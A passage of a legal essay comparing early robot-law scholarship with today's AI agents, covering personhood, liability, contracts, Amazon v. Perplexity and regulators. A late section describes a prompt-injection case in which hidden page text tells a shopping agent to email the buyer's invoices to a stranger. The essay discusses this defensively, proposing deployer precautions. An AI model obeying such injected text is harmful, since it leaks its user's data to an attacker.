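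Animals offer a partial precedent. A dog is property that its owner can sell but not torture. Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, proposed similar protection for some robots in a paper she presented at the first We Robot conference. She argued that people protect the animals they feel close to rather than those most likely to have feelings, and that they feel close to social robots too. She didn't claim that robots can suffer. She also argued that someone who gets used to mistreating a lifelike machine may become more callous towards living things. Kant made the same argument about cruelty to animals.

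Both parts of Darling's argument depend on how people react to robots. It is well established that people empathize with robots, but not that hurting a robot makes anyone crueller. Her proposal also covers only robots with a physical form, and it is hard to see what it would mean to torture a program without one. Someone could send it abusive messages, but banning them would restrict human speech for a very uncertain benefit.

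Balkin's account of substitution also complicates any single category between person and thing. If people treat a machine as a person for some purposes and as a thing for others, a court would still have to decide which rules apply for each purpose.

### A person

Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) makes the most careful early case for personhood. Solum, a law professor, asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. He imagined the change happening in stages. A human trustee first uses a program for advice, then routinely follows its investment decisions. Finally, someone setting up a trust sees no reason to pay a human trustee and names the program instead.

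One objection is that a program can't compensate anyone if it mismanages the money, but Solum replied that it could be insured. He took more seriously the objection that a program couldn't cope with unforeseen circumstances or make moral choices, and thought the answer depended on what future programs could do. He also refused to rule out that an AI might one day claim constitutional rights. Calo called Solum's an "older, wiser approach" than Chopra and White's, since Solum doubted that programs had intentions and suggested only that they might serve as legal persons for some purposes.

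The European Parliament took up a version of the idea in a resolution of 16 February 2017, suggesting that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. *Servers and Waiters* (Cofone 2018) quotes an earlier draft and says the Parliament declared robots to be electronic persons. The final text only asked the European Commission to study the idea along with other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

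Legal personhood for robots was attractive because victims could claim against the robot's own fund without having to find out which programmer or owner had been careless. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued that robots with the legal status of humans would acquire human rights, such as dignity and fair pay, while robots treated like companies or trusts would still need people to direct them. They also thought that the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. One signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, suspected manufacturers of trying to avoid responsibility.

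The experts had the better argument, because the fund can work without legal personhood. Car insurance has been compulsory for generations, although cars are not legal persons. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Copy or vote

Calo's "Copy or Vote" paradox is a thought experiment about full personhood. A program announces that it is self-aware, and no one can prove that it isn't. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the US Supreme Court called procreation one of the "basic civil rights of man", and it claims the right to reproduce in the only way it can, by copying itself. The copies are as self-aware as the original, and each wants a vote.

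If the program and all its copies each reproduced once a day, there would be about 268 million of them (2^28) after 28 days, more than the roughly 155 million people who voted in the 2024 American presidential election. No democracy could accept this, but to prevent it, the law would have to deny an apparently conscious being either the right to reproduce or the right to vote, both of which people regard as fundamental.

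The paradox suggests that our rights are compatible only because human beings reproduce slowly and can't duplicate themselves. It is a strong argument against giving software every human right, but it is less relevant to limited personhood. Companies, for example, can own property and sue, though few people think they should vote.

Copying would still be a problem for limited personhood. Unlike a person, an agent can be copied, so one with its own bank account could run up debts, transfer the money to a copy and leave its creditors with nothing. It would also be unclear who the debtor was, since a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, each with different instructions.

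### Cofone's scale

Cofone tries to develop a method for placing AI systems between tools and persons. He relies on Calo's finding, from nine American cases, that courts treat robots either as objects or as subjects. He argues that the law should instead compare each AI system with the most similar thing it already has rules for, from a tool to an adult human. The closest match depends on how much the system has of each of Calo's three qualities.

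Cofone then changed all three qualities. He dropped embodiment because it matters only where a legal rule makes it matter. If Congress taxed metal, he observes, being made of metal would matter for tax purposes but would not become a central characteristic of robots.

Cofone split emergence into unpredictability and agency. Unpredictability is how hard it is for people to foresee what a system will do, and it helps determine which people are liable. Agency is a system's own ability to respond to legal incentives, and only a system with agency could sensibly be held liable. Cofone thought no existing system had agency. His example of an unpredictable system without it is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to praise Hitler in 2016 and was shut down after sixteen hours.

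Cofone also gives social valence two meanings. One is the empathy people feel for a machine, which can justify rules about how people treat each other through it, such as rules against deception. The other is the machine's own ability to feel, on which any claim to rights depends. Cofone warned against basing a robot's rights on people's empathy for it, because the way people treat a robot doesn't establish how they ought to treat it.

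His revised ratings, without embodiment, are as follows:

| Comparison | Agency | Unpredictability | Social valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Child | High | High | Very high |
| Domesticated animal | Low | Low | High |
| Wild animal | Low | Very high | Low |
| Corporation | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Tool | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The scheme suits software agents better than Calo's original because it doesn't require them to have bodies. Cofone also anticipated a danger of shopping agents. He points out that people have learned to be wary of salesmen but not of their own devices, so a program that seems loyal while serving someone else's commercial interests can exploit them.

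A real agent is harder to place in the table. An agent that buys things is fairly unpredictable, has little agency by Cofone's definition, and arouses some fellow feeling because it writes politely. That puts it somewhere between a domesticated animal and a wild one, so the scale doesn't settle which liability rule to apply. The choice matters most here because under the common law, a tiger's keeper is liable for injuries even if they were careful, while a dog's keeper is usually liable only if they knew the dog was dangerous.

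Some of the ratings are also doubtful. Cofone gives corporations very low agency, although they respond to fines and taxes more reliably than most people do. He allows that the best comparison depends on the legal question and that any comparison is only a starting point, which makes the scheme more reasonable but less useful as a method.

### A chatbot on an airline's website

Courts have mostly preferred the simplest of the four answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the dispute over the funeral discount, the chatbot gave a wrong answer but linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read the page, and that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

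Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. A customer had no reason to think that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, but Air Canada's argument would have failed on any of the other views too. If the chatbot had been Air Canada's legal agent, the airline would normally have been liable for what the chatbot told customers, as it would for a ticket clerk. For Air Canada to avoid liability, the chatbot would have had to be a person and not the airline's employee.

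### Whose tool is a shopping agent?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a harder case because two parties could plausibly be using the tool. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the appeal ruling quoted by the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

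Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead and did not have the Assistant identify itself to websites. Identification would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that she distinguished sharply between the customer's consent and Amazon's. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but she ruled for Amazon because it had refused the Assistant access. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)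 reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days.

The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August, for reasons detailed in SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026). The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so only a person can break it. The court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It decided that the user accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and that Perplexity did not itself enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, courts resolve the doubt against liability, and the judges did not believe Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

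EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, argued that difficult questions about an AI's "intent" were irrelevant because the Assistant is a tool. This is true, but it leaves out the step that decided the case. Companies count as persons under the statute, so showing that the Assistant is a tool doesn't rule out Perplexity. The court still had to choose between the user, who asked for the product, and Perplexity, whose servers worked out what to click. One can reasonably argue that both were operating the Assistant.

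The question of who performs an automated act is older than AI agents. In comments that appear with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the ruling with a case about Cablevision, a television company that recorded programmes for customers on its own machines. In that case, the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Calo cited the same case in 2015 as an early sign that the "larger question" would be who is liable when an automated system infringes someone's rights.

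Goldman also asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon might sue them if they are the ones who enter its site. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. They limited their decision to "access" under these statutes and the evidence before them, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The result could well be different for an agent that signs in to Amazon from its provider's servers rather than the customer's computer.

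Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon were told that an unauthorized AI agent breaches Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that shopping agents should identify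 themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

Moffatt and Perplexity's users each used a program that a court called part of a website or a tool. As a result, the airline had to pay Moffatt, while Perplexity's users are legally the ones who entered Amazon's site, perhaps in breach of a contract that few of them have read.

### Laws against AI personhood

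Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws cover more than AI. Idaho's also includes animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators were reacting largely to campaigns for the rights of nature, such as a 2019 vote in Toledo, Ohio, to give Lake Erie legal rights. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, which focuses on AI, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

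The enacted laws forbid something that no American court had done. They may stop a judge from experimenting, but they don't settle who pays when an agent causes harm. Stephen Thaler, the inventor of the Creativity Machine that Calo wrote about, tried to register a copyright in a picture with the machine as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled, without relying on such a law, that an author has to be human. The law professor Annemarie Bridy had expected this in 2012, when, as Calo recounts, she wrote that the law could not give a copyright to a program that lacked legal personhood.

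There may also be a way around such statutes. Shawn Bayern, another law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. It is doubtful whether courts would tolerate a company with no members, but a law that denies personhood to AI doesn't clearly prevent this, because the legal person would be the company rather than the program.

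### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents without granting them rights, although personhood normally combines the two. At least where the stakes are high, developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when users tell them to.

"Law-Following AI" warns mainly about agents that are loyal to their users and indifferent to the law, which it calls "AI henchmen". Existing law deters human employees partly by threatening to punish them personally. A clerk who is ordered to destroy evidence may refuse because she doesn't want to go to prison. An AI agent doing her job would have no such fear, so the law could deter only her boss. The problem is worst in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits and a leader with obedient software would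 no longer need the cooperation of thousands of people who might refuse.

An AI agent's legal duty makes more sense as a standard for the companies that build and deploy it, because nobody can enforce the duty against the agent itself. An agent has no money to pay a fine, and it isn't clear that prison would mean anything to it. The companies would be at fault if their agent did something that would be illegal for a human in the same position. Courts could then discuss an agent's conduct directly without treating it as a person.

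O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is difficult to apply in practice because laws are often vague and differ from place to place. The agent that bought fireworks for a customer in California would have had to know where the parcel was going and what the state bans. A language model can probably check this better than most shoppers. But many legal questions have less clear answers, and an agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be of little use. The proposal is therefore most convincing for serious and well-defined crimes.

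### Contracts and authority

The law of software agents was a better guide to AI agents' contracts than robot law was. Calo and Balkin wrote mainly about injury, crime and speech, while the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 already covered the most ordinary thing AI agents do, buying something without anyone checking. Under section 14 of the Act, an agent's order for toner is binding, and courts can enforce it without a new legal theory.

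The older law gives less guidance on an agent's authority. Suppose the office manager's agent, which had a limit of $80, orders 400 cartridges at $70 each. If the agent is a tool, she owes the shop $28,000, unless the shop knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a rule for errors, but it protects people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, and here the manager's own program made the mistake. A related federal statute of 2000 upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, which is the point in dispute here.

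Under Chopra and White's theory, the agent had no actual authority to spend more than $80. But the shop saw only a valid account and a working card, so it could probably rely on apparent authority, and the manager would owe the same $28,000. Their approach leads to a different result mainly when the shop can see the limit. Some payment systems are starting to make such limits visible. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025), for example, lets an agent present a digitally signed record of what its user authorized. If the record shows a limit of $80, a shop that accepts an order for $28,000 can hardly claim to have been misled.

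Agency law also makes a human agent who signs a contract without authority personally liable to the other side. This rule doesn't carry over to software, because an AI agent has no assets. If the person it acted for escapes the contract, the other side has nobody to claim against, except perhaps the deployer. An electronic person with its own fund would have covered this loss, although insurance could cover it too.

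The older law was weakest where a contract depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two sides' trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer of the profiting software had known when he wrote it, because the program could only do what he had told it to. It found no guilty knowledge and ruled against Quoine. With an AI agent, there might be no programmer who had thought about prices. The user may know nothing of the deal, and the model sets the price during the negotiation. The drafters of 1999 saw that such programs might come, but left courts to decide whose knowledge would count.

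Neither electronic-agent statutes nor robot law helps much with the question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which is whether a business has to let other people's agents in. Section 14 applies once two parties are dealing with each other, and Amazon doesn't want to deal with the Assistant. The closest precedent is from 2000, when a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, to stop sending its programs to eBay without permission. Those programs only collected prices, whereas Perplexity's Assistant acts for a customer who has an Amazon account and wants to buy something. This makes Amazon's refusal harder to justify as a defence against intruders.

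## Which other assumptions about robots failed?

Besides the three qualities on Calo's list, people who wrote about robots in the early 2010s relied on assumptions about how much a robot could do, who would own and program it, and who would regulate it, and most of these fit AI agents badly. Few of them pictured a machine like Perplexity's shopping Assistant, which runs partly on the customer's computer and partly on Perplexity's servers, takes instructions in plain English, and can attempt a task on almost any website.

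### Narrow competence

Calo began his 2015 article by contrasting himself with Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who wrote about automation in the 1960s. Simon called himself "radical" about the technology, because he believed computers would one day do almost everything people can, but "conservative" about its consequences. Calo took the opposite view and expected modest technical progress to have deep effects on society and law.

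Calo's doubts about machine intelligence came partly from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of the "frame problem", the problem of how a machine that has started on a task can tell which of its beliefs it now needs to reconsider. When a checkout page rejects an order, for instance, the machine has to pick out the missing delivery address from thousands of irrelevant facts. Calo acknowledged that Fodor's argument was contested, but pointed out that AI had made very little progress in the decade or so after it. Agents now recover from such errors often enough that people pay to use them.

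*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how far AI agents have come by testing them on real freelance commissions. The test has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

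The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 acceptable results to about 99.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client and returned unsatisfactory work, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its competitors. Agents still fall short of good professionals. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. But an agent that can complete two fifths of such varied work is not narrow. Anthropic reports that the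 same underlying model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

Product liability usually starts from what a product is for. Calo's *Open Robotics* (2011) gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. If it injures a pet's tail while cleaning, the maker may be liable, because it could have anticipated the danger and changed the design or warned customers. If the owner dresses the Roomba as a frog and sends it across a busy road, as some hobbyists did to re-enact a video game, the owner is probably responsible for any harm. A general agent has no single intended use, so its developer can't easily argue that a customer misused it. The developer also can't write a warning for every possible task, and a warning that the agent "may make mistakes" doesn't help customers decide what to check.

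### Bodies first

Calo and many others expected robots to be the next great technology after the internet. In 2011 he cited Honda's prediction that it would sell as many robots as cars by 2020, and South Korea's official goal of a robot in every home by the same year. In 2015 he wrote that money was "returning to hardware". Google had bought at least seven robotics or AI companies, and Amazon had paid $775 million for a maker of warehouse robots.

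The investment did happen, but general-purpose software reached the public first. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, while the robots that many people encountered mostly did one job each.

The driverless car is the best example of a robot close to those Calo described, with a body, sensors and a single task. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

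In his Brookings paper *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Calo argued that driverless cars would prevent many accidents but cause a few of a new kind. He imagined a car that hits a pram to avoid a shopping trolley, and thought that one such headline could end autonomous driving in the United States. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A human driver would be unlikely to make that mistake. The reaction was much less drastic than Calo had feared. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, paused freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

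General-purpose robots may now get much of their competence from software developed without a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model that also writes code and answers letters, but too unreliable for a robot in the kitchen.

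The order of events changes what a court would ask about such a robot. Calo was thinking of new machines with no history. A humanoid that runs on a widely used model would come with years of published evidence about how that model handles files and payments, and a court would expect the manufacturer to know that evidence. The manufacturer and the model's developer would also probably blame each other. Calo mentions a doctrine that protects the maker of a sound component when another firm builds it into a defective machine. The developer could argue that this doctrine covers its model, and the court would have to decide what makes a general-purpose model sound.

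### One machine, one owner

A footnote in *Open Robotics* limits the article to "standalone robots". Calo pictured a household robot as something like a car, a separate machine whose owner is responsible for it. He suggested that owners insure their robots individually. The premium would depend on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, on whether it guarded the house or kept someone company, and perhaps on whether children or pets were around.

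Balkin was closer to the truth. He expected the most useful systems to be connected to the cloud and to receive updates constantly, often without the user's knowledge. He wrote that they would "not be self-contained entities". He gave the example of driverless cars that send each other information about the roads, and warned that these connections would make it harder to tell who was responsible for an accident.

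Most AI agents are even less separate. A provider runs many copies of one model on its own servers, and each copy may switch customers from one minute to the next. Customers have their own instructions, tools and stored notes, but they share the model and its weaknesses.

Insurers prefer losses that are independent of each other. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10,000 because of an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $1 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs every firm $10,000. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a single loss of $100 million about once a century. Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes. An insurer therefore needs to know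 how many of its customers depend on the same model, and assessing each customer's agent separately would not show this.

Inspecting a single unit is also of little use with AI agents. After an accident, an engineer can take a robot apart and look for a worn joint or a faulty sensor. An agent's user has no comparable object to hand over, and the same model may have served millions of other people that day without trouble. Investigators need a record of the text the model received and the tool calls it made, and access to the same version of the model. The provider holds much of this evidence and may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues.

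Recalls also work differently. A carmaker has to reach every owner, whereas a provider can withdraw or replace a hosted model for everyone at once. This makes a dangerous fault much easier to correct, but a faulty replacement spreads just as fast. American courts seldom require a manufacturer to recall a product unless a regulator has ordered it to. That rule is reasonable for a toaster the manufacturer no longer controls, but harder to defend for a model that its developer still controls and supplies again with every request. The EU's new product liability directive suits hosted models better because it can hold manufacturers liable for defects that arise after sale from their own updates, or from a failure to supply necessary safety updates.

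### Many programmers on an open platform

In *Open Robotics*, Calo distinguished between closed robots, which have a set function, run only the maker's software and are hard to alter, and open ones, which have no set function, run anyone's software and accept new parts. He wanted robots to be open because openness had helped the personal computer. People bought computers because there were programs for them, which led programmers to write more.

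His cautionary example was AIBO, Sony's robotic dog. Owners got around Sony's controls and swapped programs that taught the dog new behaviour. In 2001 Sony demanded that a popular fan site take the programs down, and the company arguably never recovered from the backlash. Sony later released a programming kit, but stopped making AIBO in 2006.

Calo feared that product liability would push companies towards closed robots. The maker of an open robot can't foresee every program people will run on it. After an accident, it may be hard to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or an application was at fault. The maker also can't blame the owner for altering a robot that was sold to be altered.

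He therefore proposed a limited immunity for makers of open robots, which he called "a kind of Section 230 immunity for robotics" in an op-ed published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. It would cover injuries caused by the owner's use of the robot, other people's software or physical changes. If an owner ran someone else's gardening program and the robot broke a neighbour's fence, the neighbour could not sue the robot's maker. Victims could still sue over the maker's own unmodified product or a negligent design.

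Calo objected that if a versatile robot ran only its maker's software, the maker would have to develop every new application itself. This was a sensible objection when each task needed its own program, but it doesn't apply to a hosted language model, because the developer can keep the model closed while customers find new uses by describing what they want. Other firms still add tools and instructions, so the ecosystem Calo hoped for partly exists, but most of the model's behaviour comes from training by one company.

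That company would fit awkwardly into his proposal. He would have protected the makers of platforms, because their machines have no set function, but not software developers, because software usually has a particular purpose and its developers can better anticipate how people will use it. The developer of a general model resembles both, since it makes software without a particular purpose. His reason for immunity is a better guide here than his categories. He wanted to protect makers from the consequences of other people's contributions, and when a hosted model deletes the wrong files by itself, the harm comes from the developer's own contribution.

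Open-weight models are closer to what Calo wanted. Their developers publish the numerical settings, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards. The best ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading hosted models. The case for immunity is stronger for these models because the developer loses control after publishing them. But if someone fine-tunes such a model on a narrow task and it misbehaves on unrelated tasks, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, it will be hard to tell whether the fine-tuning or the original design was at fault.

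Openness also improves security less than Calo expected. He noted that many people considered open-source software more secure because outsiders could examine it for weaknesses. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as much as they like, but they can't read its weights the way they would read a program's source code.

Calo was right that many leading companies would choose closed systems. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but charging for access and preventing misuse are more obvious reasons. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable to everyone with strong safeguards, and offers the same underlying model under the name Mythos to organizations it has approved for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. It could not enforce this distinction if it published the model's weights.

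The European product liability directive gives tinkerers some protection in another way, by exempting free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product can still be liable for the product's defects.

### A separate regulator

Calo's Brookings paper begins with reports that Toyota cars were accelerating without warning. The federal car safety agency found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedals, but other experts suspected a software fault, and Congress ordered a search for electronic causes. The agency lacked the expertise for this, so it asked NASA engineers to help. In 2011 they found no electronic cause. Calo thought the government could not keep borrowing NASA engineers whenever a complicated machine went wrong.

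Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission that would start with a handful of engineers and legal and policy experts. It would fund research, advise other agencies and legislators, bring interested parties together, and submit briefs in court cases about complex software and hardware. It would not make rules, at least at first. The United States had created agencies in response to radio, railways and aircraft, and Calo saw no reason to think it would stop creating them for new technologies.

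His main complaint was that officials dealt with robots piecemeal. One agency handled drones, another driverless cars and a third surgical robots, and they learned little from each other. Nevada had to replace the definition of driverless cars in its first law on them because it would have covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems.

A critic in Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* accepted that Calo had good intentions but cited bureaucratic precedents against his plan for an advisory body. Calo conceded that existing institutions, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could do some of the work, but he thought that spreading expertise across several institutions would make less sense as robotics grew.

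The United States did not create the commission Calo proposed. The closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests advanced models and works with companies on standards. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models and advises the government, but it cannot forbid a company to release one. Both are centres of expertise, much as Calo wanted, but they focus on AI models rather than robots.

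The EU went further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Calo had thought it "deeply inadvisable" to start with a body that could regulate anything involving robots. The EU's approach is narrower, because the strongest obligations on general-purpose models apply only to the most capable ones.

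Calo's argument for shared expertise is stronger for AI agents than it was for robots. A drone and a surgical robot have some legal problems in common, but one language model can work in a hospital, a bank and a car. If regulators examine it separately, they will repeat each other's tests, and each may miss a weakness that only shows up in another setting. They still need their own specialists, since someone can understand how a model behaves without knowing how to run an operating theatre.

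### Agents that can be misled by what they read

Robot law scholars knew that people might give machines spoken orders. *Open Robotics* mentions HERB, a robotic butler that could follow basic commands such as "please clean this mess". But they largely missed that a machine that takes instructions in ordinary language may also take them from the wrong person.

Developers train a language model to give its user's words priority, but the model receives those words and the web pages it opens as one text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and information. Suppose the agent that orders printer toner opens a seller's page with a request, written in white on a white background, to email the buyer's last ten invoices to a certain address. The office manager can't see the request, but the model can read it and may obey. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

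Balkin came fairly close to describing the problem. He warned that every opportunity to improve a system is also a possible target for hackers, and that hacked software can fail instantly in ways that aren't obvious. He also expected robots and AI systems to take in "new information and new programming from multiple sources". He treated data and software updates as separate, but new information can work like new programming for an AI agent.

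Calo gave an example that is closer in one respect. Some radios can choose their own frequency, and he noted that someone could make one interfere with other signals by giving it false information that it was in the mountains of Colorado instead of San Francisco. Nobody has to alter the radio's code. But the radio is only wrong about its location, whereas a misled agent may adopt a stranger's goal.

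Hacking laws mostly assume that an intruder gets into someone else's computer. The dishonest toner seller only writes on its own website, and the buyer's agent comes to read it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers people who knowingly transmit "information" and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. That provision might apply if the hidden text caused the agent to delete files, but copying ten invoices less clearly counts as damage. A prosecutor could more easily charge the seller with fraud.

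The buyer's claim against the deployer would probably be for negligence. Developers have known about prompt injection for years, so a deployer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The deployer could have prevented the agent from sending email while shopping, or required the manager's approval before any document left the company. These precautions don't depend on the model recognizing a trick, so they are more reliable than telling it to be careful.

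### Balkin's case against essential qualities

Balkin would not have been surprised that these assumptions failed. He pointed out that in 1991, people used the internet mostly to send email and exchange files. If asked for its essential features, they might have said that it crossed borders, sent information cheaply and let people communicate anonymously. By 1999 it was clear that they had overestimated the anonymity. Several years later, the most prominent feature seemed to be how cheaply strangers could organize a joint project, such as a piece of open-source software.

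He argued that such lists describe how people currently use a technology and what they imagine doing with it next. Lawyers also notice whatever causes trouble for existing rules. This explains why someone looking at robots in 2011 might have seen separate machines that needed a new program for each task. Both features were real, but they depended on how engineers built robots at the time.

Balkin also cautioned against confusing "the vividness of our imagination with certainty". He noted that people have told stories about artificial beings since ancient Greece, where Daedalus was said to have made statues so lifelike that they had to be chained up. Readers who know Frankenstein and the Terminator may feel they already know what robots will do.

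Balkin's objection is persuasive, but it gives lawyers little to work with before a technology is in wide use. Someone has to propose a description before others can find out where it is wrong. Balkin foresaw connected systems and the blurring of robots with software, but not agents that strangers could redirect with a sentence.

Calo's best defence is that his list gave later scholars a starting point to revise. He argued that a field that understands a technology's challenges at the outset has a better chance of asking sensible questions, and he quoted Simon's view that early interpretations should be "the beginning and not the end of public discussion". Cofone dropped embodiment from the list and divided emergence in two. Balkin called Calo's account the likely starting point for future research, and developed the substitution effect by correcting the list's third item.
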